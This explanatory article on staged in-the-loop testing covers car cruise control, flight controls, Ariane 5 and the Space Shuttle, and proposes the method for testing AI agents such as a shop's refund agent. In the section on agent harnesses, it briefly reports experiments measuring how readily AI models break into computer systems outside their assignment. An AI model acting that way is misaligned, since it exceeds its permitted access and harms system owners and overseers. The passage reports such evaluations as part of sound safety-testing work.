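# Staged in-the-loop testing as a model for deploying AI agents

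## What is being tested in a car controller, an aircraft computer and an AI agent?

In-the-loop testing is used for control systems, such as the software that holds a car at a set speed or moves the control surfaces of an aircraft. The system runs in real or simulated surroundings. Its actions change those surroundings, and the changes determine its next inputs. Car and aircraft makers do this testing in stages. They start by simulating everything, then replace the simulated parts with real ones, one after another, and they set criteria that the system must meet before each new stage.

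AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools, which are software functions that look up or change something. A shop might connect an agent to its orders, payments and email, and each action then affects the records and people the agent deals with next. Developers already test agents with stand-in tools, on isolated computers and on small groups of customers, a sequence that looks like the one engineers use for cars.

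### The feedback loop

Control engineers use the same names for the parts of a cruise control system as for those of any system of this type. A sensor on the wheels measures the car's speed. The controller, a program on a small computer, compares that speed with the one the driver has set and calculates how far to open the throttle. The throttle is an actuator, a part that turns a calculated number into a physical effect. The plant is the physical thing that the controller acts on, in this case the car, with its weight and its engine. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle starts again. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as two systems that influence each other in a cycle, and an open loop as one in which something breaks that cycle.

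Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate such a loop for a car of 1,600 kg travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The speed $v$ changes according to

$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = F - F_d$$

where $m$ is the mass, $F$ is the driving force, which grows with the throttle, and $F_d$ is the sum of gravity on a slope, rolling friction and air drag. The controller sets the throttle $u$, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), using the error $e$, which is the set speed minus the measured speed:

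$$u = k_p\,e + k_i \int e\,dt$$

The first term responds to the current error. With $k_p = 0.5$, a shortfall of 1 m/s opens the throttle by half its range. The second term adds up past errors, so the throttle keeps opening while a shortfall lasts. On a level road, the simulated car needs a throttle setting of 0.17. When it reaches a 4-degree hill, the throttle rises almost to full, the speed error stays below 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds. The main attraction of feedback is that the controller corrects for the hill using only the car's speed, without measuring the slope.

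A badly designed feedback loop can become unstable, so that each correction overshoots and requires a larger one in the other direction. In an aircraft, this can be fatal. Many modern aircraft have no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Instead, a flight-control computer reads the stick and the motion sensors and sends commands to the actuators that move the surfaces. The plant is the airframe in moving air. The loop also includes the pilot, who feels the aircraft respond and adjusts the stick.

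### Why a list of inputs and outputs cannot test a loop

Programmers test much ordinary software with a list of fixed inputs and expected outputs. A function that adds 20 per cent tax, for example, passes if it returns 120 for a price of 100. The same method works for small parts of a cruise controller, such as the rule that pressing the brake pedal switches it off, but it fails for the loop as a whole.

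Suppose a tester records the wheel speeds from a drive over a hill and plays them back to a new version of the controller. At one moment the old version set the throttle to 0.55 and the new version sets it to 0.65. The tester cannot tell from the recording whether this is a fault or an improvement, because the extra throttle would have made the car go faster and changed every later reading. The right output also depends on earlier readings. At 19.5 m/s, the right throttle setting at the foot of the hill differs from the right setting after ten seconds of climbing, when the integral term has had time to grow.

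Murray and Åström's simulation of a steeper hill reveals a fault that exists only in the loop. At 6 degrees, the throttle reaches its limit while the car is still too slow, and the integral term keeps growing. By the time the car regains its set speed, the term is so large that it holds the throttle open, and the car overshoots. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by resetting the integral when the throttle reaches its limit. A tester who checked each output separately against the formula above would find nothing wrong.

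Control engineers therefore write requirements for how a system behaves over a whole run. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, list the most common ones: the system must settle, it must settle close enough to the target, and it must do so within a set time. They write that the controller and the plant "cannot be evaluated separately".

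### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or remember yesterday's session, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, runs the tool calls, keeps the memory and enforces the permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that a model without a tool interface can neither perceive its environment nor alter it. In a car, sensors and actuators perform these two functions.

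A support agent for an online shop might have three tools, which let it read an order, issue a refund and send an email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness gives the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a description of the tools. The model produces a request to read the order, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The order shows a £40 kettle, delivered three days ago. The model requests a £40 refund. The payment system takes too long to respond, so the harness returns an error.

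The right next step depends on whether the money has already gone out, because a second request would pay the customer twice if it has, and giving up would leave the customer with a broken kettle and no money if it hasn't. A tester cannot write the payment system's next reply in advance, because it depends on what the agent has just done. The customer's next message also depends on whether the agent asks for a photograph or pays at once, and both may be acceptable ways to handle the complaint.

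The three tools differ in how far the shop can undo their effects. Reading an order changes no records, but it gives the agent the customer's address and purchases, which a later email could disclose. The shop can sometimes cancel a refund before the payment company processes it, but after that it has to ask the customer to return the money. The shop can't reliably recall an email, so it can only send a correction.

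Permissions determine which of these actions the agent may take alone. The shop could write in the prompt that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval, or it could program the harness to block them until a manager approves. Only the programmed block is a permission in the strict sense. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) classes written guidance as something the model sees but may not follow. The paper also separates permissions from isolation, because either can fail while the other holds. An agent confined to the shop's own systems can still refund the wrong customer, because those systems include the payment tool.

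| Part of the loop | Cruise controller | Flight-control computer | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Wheel-speed sensor | Motion sensors and the pilot's stick | Order records, tool replies, customer's messages |
| What selects the next action | Control software | Control software, usually on several computers | Model and harness |
| What carries it out | Throttle and brakes | Actuators on the control surfaces | Refund tool and email tool |
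| What the action changes | The car's motion | The aircraft's motion | The shop's records and money, and the customer |

The agent differs in the last row because it has no plant in the engineers' sense. It acts on data and people, and no equation like the one for the car describes how a disappointed customer will respond.

Definitions of the harness also differ. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* treats the tools as a separate part, alongside the model, the harness and the environment in which the agent runs, while Gertler and colleagues include the tool interface in the harness. For a tester, the exact boundary matters less than including the harness in the system under test. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, the same model solved 2 per cent in one harness and 12 per cent in another, though the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. Safety results can vary even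 more. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments at OpenAI on how readily its models break into computer systems outside their assignment. The measured rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the harness and system prompt of a released product. The figure comes from one evaluation, but it is a strong reason not to credit a test result to the model alone, and to treat a change of harness after the test as a change to the system the shop tested.

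### Verification, validation and fidelity

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA phrases these as the questions "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" NASA asks for validation under realistic or simulated conditions, with typical users in mind.

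A cruise controller passes verification if it stays within the error its specification allows, such as 1 m/s on a 4-degree hill. It may still fail validation, for example because it changes the throttle so abruptly that drivers switch it off. Suppose the refund agent's specification allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The agent passes verification if it applies that rule without error. But if the shop sells many Christmas presents in November, the agent will turn away people who unwrapped a broken kettle on 25 December, because of a fault in the specification.

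Verifying an agent requires checking more than its own account of what it did. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". A tester would check whether the database contains a reservation. For the refund agent, the tester would check the payment records, including for a second payment.

When part of a test is simulated, the result also depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated part behaves like the real one in the respects that matter to the test. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that passes a large set of simulated trials and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The trials could not have exposed the problem because the simulated gripper yielded in an idealised way and the simulated clock was perfectly regular. More detail does not always make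 a test better. A model of a car needs the right mass and engine power to test cruise control, but it can leave out the doors. A stand-in refund tool that always reports success is good enough for checking whether an agent picks the right amount, but useless for checking what the agent does after a timeout.

### The reason for stages

Testing the finished car on a real road gives the highest fidelity, and NASA quotes a saying in favor of realistic tests, "Test as you fly, and fly as you test." The usual argument for starting earlier, in simulation, is cost. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated the cost of correcting a requirements mistake in a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a similar system, counting a correction during the requirements phase as 1 unit.

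| Phase in which the mistake comes to light | Cost of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

These are estimates, and one of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project. The trend is plausible for any system with hardware, since engineers may need new parts and have to repeat earlier tests after a late change.

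For pure software, however, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort of fixing a problem when it surfaced in a later phase. Their paper, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They traced nearly every citation of the claim that later fixes take more effort to one 1981 book and related works by its author. All 171 projects followed the same development method, which may limit how far the finding extends. Still, an agent is software, and a shop can often reword an instruction or lower a refund limit in minutes, before or after launch. Avoiding harder repairs later is therefore a weak reason for testing agents in stages.

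Preventing harm is a better reason to test before deployment than saving repair effort. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of repair but not the damage a fault does beforehand. A shop that corrects its agent in five minutes has still paid out the wrong refunds and sent the wrong emails. Simulation also lets engineers create conditions too risky to try with a real plant, such as a sensor failing at speed. *How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?*, a blog post from the simulation software maker MathWorks, gives the example of a battery-cooling controller whose backup logic does not start when the temperature sensor drops out. A simulation on a desktop computer can reveal this fault without putting a battery at risk.

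Testing in stages also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Mandrioli and colleagues simulated an electric motor that had to turn to a given angle, and introduced two unrelated faults. One was an error in a software calculation, and the other was a hardware timing fault that made the software run every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05. The two faults made the motor oscillate in similar ways. Testing the same software without the faulty hardware would distinguish the two, because the oscillation would remain only if the software caused it.

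Engineers test in stages to find each fault at the cheapest and safest stage that can reveal it. Windup appears in a pure simulation if the simulated throttle has a limit. A processor too slow for its task can go unnoticed until the code runs on that processor. The stages have names, from model-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop, and engineers separate them with gates, which are criteria fixed in advance. With the refund agent, a stand-in tool can reveal a wrong amount, but only real customers can show whether they understand the emails.

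Anyone who wants to use this method for agents has to ask which stages carry over to a system that acts on records and people, and what a pass at one stage lets a tester conclude about the next. Even for machines, a later pass does not make the earlier tests redundant. Mandrioli and colleagues put ten faults into the software of a small drone. Two of the faults crashed it in real flight and in a simulation of its hardware, but a test on the real control board missed them.

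## What does each in-the-loop stage make real, and which faults does it expose?

The first four stages make the controller real, one layer at a time, while the car stays simulated. Engineers start with a design model, turn it into compiled code, move the code to the processor that will run it in the car, and then connect the complete control unit. They bring in a real car only after these stages, first in simulated surroundings and then on a test track.

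| Stage | Controller | Car | A fault that can first appear here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | Design model | Simulated | Windup on a steep hill |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Compiled code on a desktop computer | Simulated | Small corrections that round to zero |
| Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) | Code on the car's own type of processor | Simulated, and waits for the processor | Calculations that take too long |
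| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | Complete control unit | Simulated in real time | Delays that make the loop unstable |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Complete control unit | Real, in simulated surroundings | An engine that responds more slowly than its model |
| Track test | Complete control unit | Real, on a closed road | Disturbances from wind, bumps and wet tarmac |

Companies use these names loosely. *Full Virtualization of Renault's Engine Management Software and Application to System Development* (2018) describes Renault's process for engine software, in which MIL includes comparing the design model with the generated code. MathWorks would call that comparison SIL.

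### From a design model to compiled code

In MIL, the controller is a block diagram or a set of equations that runs on a desktop computer beside a model of the car. The tester measures the speed error, the time the car takes to settle and the throttle's movement. This stage exposes mistakes in the control method, such as an unstable loop or a throttle that flutters around the set speed. An engineer can fix them quickly because there is no generated code or processor yet.

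MIL cannot reveal faults in anything the model leaves out, and a simple model of the cruise controller leaves out delays and fixed-point arithmetic, which both matter later. Its throttle responds to a speed reading at once, and its floating-point arithmetic can represent very small numbers as well as large ones. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025), engineers keep these floating-point results as reference values. At SIL they replace the model with executable code that uses fixed-point arithmetic, as the target processor will.

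A fixed-point number has a set number of binary digits after the point. With 8 of them, the smallest possible change is 1/256, or about 0.0039. That can be too coarse for the integral term, which a digital controller builds up in small steps. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on programming controllers of this kind, gives the rule, which in the notation used for the cruise controller is

$$I_{\text{new}} = I_{\text{old}} + k_i\,e\,h$$

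where $h$ is the time between updates. Suppose the controller updates every 0.01 seconds and both of its gains, $k_p$ and $k_i$, are 0.5. The car reaches a gentle slope that needs 0.1 more throttle than the level road. It slows until it is 0.2 m/s below the set speed, at which point the proportional term supplies the extra throttle ($0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$). The integral term should now take over and bring the car back to its set speed. At each update it should grow by

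$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

In model-in-the-loop (MIL) testing, each update changes the stored value by 0.001, and the speed error disappears. In the compiled code, 0.001 is less than half of the smallest possible change, so it rounds to zero. The stored value stays the same, so the next update also rounds to zero, and the car stays 0.2 m/s too slow for as long as the slope lasts, although the same design passed at MIL.

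The integral term responds only when a step reaches half of 1/256, which takes an error of about 0.39 m/s, or 1.4 km/h. A specification that tolerates an error of 1 m/s would therefore not catch this fault. A tester would find it by running the same slope at MIL and SIL and comparing the results, which engineers call a back-to-back test. Updating the controller more often makes the problem worse. At one update per millisecond, each step is ten times smaller, and the controller would ignore errors of up to 3.9 m/s. Storing the integral with more binary digits fixes this. With 16 digits after the point, the same step of 0.001 is about 66 times the smallest possible change. *Implementation* notes that when a controller calculates only the change in its output, short numbers are often good enough for the changes, but precision matters where the controller adds them up.

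### The target processor

SIL code runs on a desktop computer, which is usually much faster than the processor in a car. At PIL, engineers move the code to the target processor and leave the simulated car on the desktop. They check that the processor gives the same answers as the desktop, and they measure how much memory the code uses and how long each update takes. MathWorks notes that processors differ in word length, floating-point support, memory and interrupt handling, so code that finishes its updates on time on a desktop may run too slowly on a small chip.

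Suppose the controller has to update every 10 milliseconds, and an update takes 0.1 milliseconds on the desktop but 12 on the car's processor. The controller would miss every deadline on the road. At PIL the simulation normally pauses until the processor replies, so the graph of the simulated car's speed looks just as it did at SIL, and the tester has to check the timing measurements to find the fault. Even those may not include the slowest case, because the time depends on the inputs used in the test.

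Engineers keep the simulated car at this stage because a fixed list of inputs cannot test a feedback loop. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that a conventional processor test for spacecraft can measure timing and computing resources, but not how well the software performs. The simulated hill also makes the cruise controller run code that a fixed list of inputs might miss, such as the reset that prevents windup.

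Car makers often have software ready before the hardware exists. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (Dingler and Boenke, 2026) describes a prototype that uses AI agents to write a software model of a processor. The model runs the same compiled program as the real chip, and an automated process corrects the model where it differs from a reference simulator. The results are qualitative, but they suggest that the method can make such models reliable enough to start testing early. An instruction-accurate model like this reproduces each instruction's result but not necessarily its timing, so it doesn't replace PIL as a timing test.

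Renault built a virtual control unit for a different reason, to look for faults in the interactions between software modules earlier. Its engineers tested each module with only its essential connections to the others, and they didn't see all the modules interact until they ran them on the real control unit.

### The complete control unit

At HIL, the car simulation runs in real time and no longer pauses for the control unit. A real-time computer calculates the car's motion at fixed intervals, typically every millisecond in the car industry, according to *Development and Testing of Automotive Ethernet-Networks together in one Tool* (2014). The rig then turns the calculated speed into the electrical signal that a wheel sensor would produce. If the sensor counts the teeth on a 48-tooth ring and the tyre is 2 metres around, then at 20 m/s the wheel turns ten times a second and the rig generates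 480 pulses a second. The control unit counts the pulses and sends a real electrical command for the throttle. The rig measures that command, calculates the new driving force, and updates the car's speed. It also generates the messages that the car's other control units would send over the data network, with the right content and timing.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing in the Context of ISO 26262* (Himmler, Lamberg and Beine, 2012) reports that the car industry's safety standard names HIL as suitable for testing anything from a single control unit to a network that amounts to a whole virtual vehicle.

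HIL mainly adds real time. Signals take time to pass through sensors, networks and circuits, and a delay can make a stable loop unstable. If the car's speed swings above and below the set speed in a regular wave, the controller pushes against each swing, but its correction always arrives a little late. Engineers express this delay as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A correction that is 180 degrees, or half a cycle, late pushes the speed further in the direction it is already swinging.

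The danger is greatest at the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, where the correction is exactly as large as the error that caused it. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is the extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before the total reaches 180 degrees. A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds leaves the size of the wave unchanged and adds a lag of $\omega_c\tau$ radians. The loop therefore reaches the edge of stability when

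$$\omega_c\,\tau = \varphi_m$$

For a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees, which is $\pi/4$ or 0.785 radians, and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second,

$$\tau = \frac{0.785}{10} = 0.0785 \text{ seconds}$$

With more than about 78 milliseconds of added delay, each swing in the car's speed is larger than the one before. Even a 40-millisecond delay uses up 23 of the 45 degrees, so the speed oscillates for longer before it settles at the set speed.

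Several delays that look harmless can together exceed 78 milliseconds. *Implementation* estimates that reading a sensor at intervals adds an average delay of half an interval in a well-organised program, but often several intervals in practice. For a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds, that delay could be 30 milliseconds instead of 5. If a filter that smooths the sensor signal adds another 30 and the data network adds 20, the total is 80 milliseconds and the loop is unstable, even though no part is faulty.

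A crossover frequency of 10 radians per second is fast for cruise control, since a heavy car changes speed slowly. The lecture notes *stability margins* give an example with the same 45-degree phase margin at 0.8 radians per second. By the same formula, that loop could tolerate almost a second of delay. With the same margin, slower loops can tolerate more delay, which is why MathWorks considers PIL sufficient for a research prototype of a slow system, such as battery cooling, but not for a motor drive. An engineer who knows the delays can also add them to the model at MIL, but often nobody knows the total until the real unit is running.

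### Deliberate faults and an independent stop

A HIL rig lets engineers introduce faults on purpose. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses a rig that combines a real control unit with a real data network, steering wheel and pedals. It first records a run without faults, called the golden run. It then repeats the run with a fault, such as multiplying the speed sensor's reading by a wrong factor, and records what changes in the engine and the car's motion.

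If a cruise control system's sensor reports only 90 per cent of the true speed, the controller accelerates until the reading reaches the target of 20 m/s. The car is then travelling at 22.2 m/s, or 80 km/h instead of 72. The feedback loop cannot correct the speed because the measured error is zero. The control unit needs a separate check, such as a comparison with another wheel, and fault injection shows whether that check works.

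The engineer chooses the type of fault, its location and its timing. The set-up in *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) changes the signals between the control unit and the simulator, so the software under test does not have to be modified. Other faults have to be injected deeper in the system. *FaultGene* (2026), which concerns automated driving, delays sensor data and shifts the assumed position of a sensor. It also flips single bits inside the processors to imitate hardware errors.

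A rig with moving parts, such as a throttle motor or a brake, also needs a stop that works even if the controller has failed, for example a switch that cuts the motor's power. A stop command sent through the controller would be useless in that case. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its first flight in June 1996 had such an independent stop. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the self-destruct system responded to the breaking of the links between the boosters and the main stage. It did not rely on the computers that had steered the rocket off course.

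### What the Ariane 5 rig left out

The accident also shows how a HIL rig can miss a fault. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, units that measure its orientation and movement. Their software came largely from the earlier Ariane 4. One calculation, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

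The project had run a large number of closed-loop simulations of the whole flight with many real parts in the loop, but software modules imitated the output of the two inertial units. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units. They dropped the plan in 1992, arguing that the units had already passed their own tests and that the rig could not generate precise enough signals for them. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that equipment was fit for Ariane 5 because it had passed tests on its own or flown on Ariane 4. It concluded that the simulations could have detected the failure if they had included the real units.

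However, exposing the fault did not strictly require real hardware. After the accident, a computer simulation close to a SIL test reproduced the whole chain of events by combining the units' software with the actual trajectory. Neither the units' specification nor their earlier tests had included Ariane 5's trajectory, and that omission mattered at least as much as the missing equipment. A test on real hardware would not have exposed the fault if engineers had used an Ariane 4 trajectory.

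### A real car in simulated surroundings

Vehicle-in-the-loop tests make the engine, gearbox and brakes real. One way is to put the car on a dynamometer, a machine that holds the car in place and resists its wheels. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes one at the University of Tennessee that also lets the car steer while it drives through a virtual copy of a road. To imitate a 4-degree hill for a 1,600 kg car, a dynamometer has to add the part of the car's weight that pulls it back down the slope:

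$$1{,}600 \times 9.81 \times \sin 4^\circ \approx 1{,}100 \text{ newtons}$$

The tester can now measure fuel consumption and how abruptly the car accelerates, as well as the speed error. If the real engine takes longer to build up force than its model did, the loop has an extra lag that no earlier stage included. The hill and the air are still simulated, so an error in the air drag model would remain hidden.

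In another version, a real car drives while the simulator supplies the other traffic. This suits adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, because a mistake causes only a simulated collision. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025), a real car brakes behind a virtual one and keeps its distance, though the size of the laboratory limits how complex the traffic can be. The method can also measure performance. For *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020), researchers placed a petrol Mazda and an electric Nissan in simulated traffic to measure their energy use.

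Test tracks add real road surfaces and weather. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes combining track testing with simulation at Mcity, a closed test facility, where a real car on a real road receives radio messages about virtual vehicles. Virtual vehicles don't reflect radar waves, so this set-up tests the car's decisions but not its ability to detect traffic. Testing detection requires a physical target on the track. Even then, a track has few of the situations that arise on public roads, which is tolerable for ordinary cruise control but a serious gap for self-driving cars.

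### From the laboratory to flight

Aircraft makers follow a similar order, but they group the real parts into a few large installations. They start with desktop simulation, then connect the flight computers, their software and the wiring in an integration laboratory. An "iron bird" adds real hydraulics and actuators, mounted on a frame in roughly the positions they will have in the aircraft. The makers then test the finished aircraft on the ground, and finally in flights that gradually widen the range of permitted speeds, heights and manoeuvres.

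Smith, Fouts and Mesmer describe how NASA and its contractor Rockwell did this for the Space Shuttle in *Development and Implementation of the Verification Process for the Shuttle Avionics System*. Engineers used analysis programs to check the stability of the control system in normal and abnormal conditions. The Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory in Houston, which had a complete set of flight-type electronics and cables, covered the ascent, and a second laboratory in California covered the descent. Chambers (1977) explains in *Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory* that where real equipment was not feasible, NASA built simulators with the same electrical connections as the missing part. A separate hydraulics laboratory tested the flight controls. Engineers checked a laboratory's results against those of the analysis programs before using it for formal tests, and later used test results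 to correct the programs.

Most of the testing took place in laboratories, and NASA tested the spacecraft itself only when a test needed the whole vehicle, as end-to-end checks of the flight controls did. Early laboratory tests of the system that would control the orbiter's return from space revealed problems that forced a major redesign of the flight software.

Mild conditions in a laboratory can also hide a fault. The type of computer that NASA chose for the Shuttle worked well on a test bench in an air-conditioned room. It overheated in a hangar, on the iron bird for NASA's F-8 aircraft, and IBM had to change the coating process for the computer's circuit boards.

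In 1977, NASA tested the orbiter as a glider in five flights, each time carrying it up on a Boeing 747 and releasing it. *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays* (Riley and Miller, 1980) describes how the conditions became harder. A cone covered the rocket nozzles at the tail for the first three flights, and NASA removed it for the fourth. The fifth flight was the first to land on a concrete runway, where the pilot had to touch down at a particular spot.

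The first four landings were uneventful. On the fifth, the orbiter began to pitch up and down near the runway and then to roll, because the pilot's corrections were reinforcing the motion they were meant to stop. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. It ended when the pilot let go of the controller. The control surfaces had been moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and the software had given pitch commands priority, which blocked roll commands for almost 0.8 seconds.

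Delay was one of the suspected causes of the oscillation. Powers (1984), in *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing*, puts the delay in the orbiter's controls at about 0.2 seconds, and *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation* gives the frequency of the pilot's movements as 3 to 3.5 radians per second. The delay alone therefore added a lag of 34 to 40 degrees, by the formula used for the cruise controller. Riley and Miller tested the effect of delay in a simulator, where pilots had to follow another aircraft closely. Oscillations occurred when the added delay was about as long as the orbiter's and disappeared when it was shorter. The experiment left out the limit on the speed of the control surfaces, so it shows that delay was enough to cause oscillation in that task, but not how much each cause contributed to the orbiter's oscillation.

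Ground simulators had trouble reproducing the fault even after everyone knew about it. In a simulator with a moving cockpit, pilots made normal landings with little sign of oscillation. An aircraft programmed to fly like the orbiter did reproduce the fault, using the same predicted model of the orbiter's behaviour, so the model was probably not the problem. Powers concluded that ground simulation "does not produce the same sense of urgency" as flight. A later comparison between a second ground simulator and the aircraft was more misleading, because pilots' average ratings of the orbiter's general handling agreed to within half a point on a ten-point scale even though their ratings of its tendency to oscillate still differed considerably.

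Once engineers had measurements from the fifth flight, they could reliably reproduce the oscillation in a much simpler simulator with a cockpit that did not move. They gave pilots ten seconds to line up with a target 30 metres away, choosing the time and distance so that the pilots' corrections matched the frequencies seen in flight. They used this simulator to develop a filter that makes the orbiter less sensitive to the stick when the pilot moves it at a dangerous frequency. NASA also stopped asking pilots to land at a fixed spot and tied the touchdown to the orbiter's speed instead.

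## How do engineers decide that a system may pass to the next stage?

Engineers compare the test results with a gate, a set of criteria that they fix before testing begins. The order matters, because a team that chooses the permitted speed error after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that its controller already meets. For the cruise controller, a gate between the software-in-the-loop (SIL) and processor-in-the-loop (PIL) stages might look like this:

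| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Traced requirements | Each requirement, such as switching off when the driver brakes, has links to its code and its tests |
| Entry criteria | Programmers have frozen the code, and the simulated car has passed its own checks |
| Exit criteria | On a 4-degree hill, the speed error stays below 1 m/s and the car is back at its set speed within 20 seconds |
| Coverage | The tests have exercised the code as thoroughly as its safety level requires |
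| Back-to-back agreement | The car's speed with the compiled code stays within 0.1 m/s of its speed with the design model |
| Defects | No known fault could make the car accelerate unexpectedly, and any other open fault has a written justification |
| Approval | A named engineer who did not write the code signs the decision |

Entry criteria keep a team from running tests whose results it could not interpret. For example, if programmers change the code during a week of testing, Monday's results and Friday's results apply to different versions of the program. Engineers can also follow the links between requirements, code and tests forwards to find requirements that nobody has tested, or backwards to find code that no requirement calls for.

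The approver has to use judgement, for example about which defects can wait. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, the person responsible for releasing a system for production must put their name and signature on the release document.

### Stricter gates for more dangerous failures

ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers set the level for each hazard by rating how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm.

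Suppose a fault opens the throttle fully on a motorway. The crash could kill, and motorway driving is common, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. The hazard is then ASIL B if at least 99 per cent of drivers could brake in time, and ASIL D if fewer than 90 per cent could. Hazards below ASIL A need only a company's ordinary quality management.

The standard marks test methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level. According to Parasoft, a maker of testing tools, fault injection is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D, while tests based on requirements are highly recommended at every level.

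Aircraft makers use DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. Its levels run from A, for the most dangerous failures, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that tests exist for every requirement. Rapita Systems, a software tool maker, counts 71 objectives at level A.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage required |
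|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires more independent checking. Someone other than the developer has to verify 33 objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

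The two industries also differ in who audits the evidence. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains how the US aviation regulator applies DO-178C. A company should meet every objective for its software's level, send certain documents to a certification office, and provide any other evidence on request. It may propose a different method, but if it chooses this one, it cannot follow only the parts that are convenient. The regulator also authorises some manufacturers' employees to grant approvals on its behalf, so the auditor may work for the company being audited.

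ISO 26262 gives no government office a comparable role. It calls for a safety assessment by assessors who must be more independent at higher ASILs. At ASIL D, the assessor must come from outside the department that developed the system, with separate management and no stake in its release, but can still be employed by the car maker.

### Agreement between two versions

A back-to-back test checks that converting a design from one form to another has not changed its behaviour. In the cruise control example in MathWorks' *Evaluate Status of Back-to-Back Testing for Software Units*, the testing software runs the same test on the model and on the code generated from it, and compares their outputs at each time step.

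The compiled code's outputs rarely match the model's exactly, because the code rounds its numbers. PikeTec's *Model-in-Loop Testing with TPT* describes a tool in which testers set one tolerance for values and another for time, so that a correct signal can still pass if it arrives slightly late. The tolerances must be loose enough to avoid false alarms from harmless rounding but tight enough to catch real faults.

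The choice of which signal to compare matters as much as the tolerance. The rounding fault in the cruise controller's compiled code leaves the car 0.2 m/s too slow on a gentle slope. But the throttle settles at almost the same position as in the design model, because the slope demands nearly the same force at either speed. A tester who compared only throttle positions could miss the fault, but comparing speeds with a tolerance below 0.2 m/s would reveal it.

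Where a suitable model exists, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 recommends this back-to-back comparison of model and code at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. A team can use other methods if it justifies them, although it would need a good argument to skip the test at ASIL D. The tool maker MathWorks also writes that the standard recommends the test. PikeTec, another tool maker, writes that the standard requires it, which is too strong.

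The design model and the code generated from it can agree perfectly and still share a mistake. If the model lacks the reset that prevents windup, the code will lack it too, and both will overshoot by the same amount after a 6-degree hill.

### How much of the code the tests have exercised

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) stresses that engineers should write tests from the requirements and only then measure which code those tests reached. Someone who writes tests from the code tends to accept whatever the code produces as the right answer, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmers forgot. If the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

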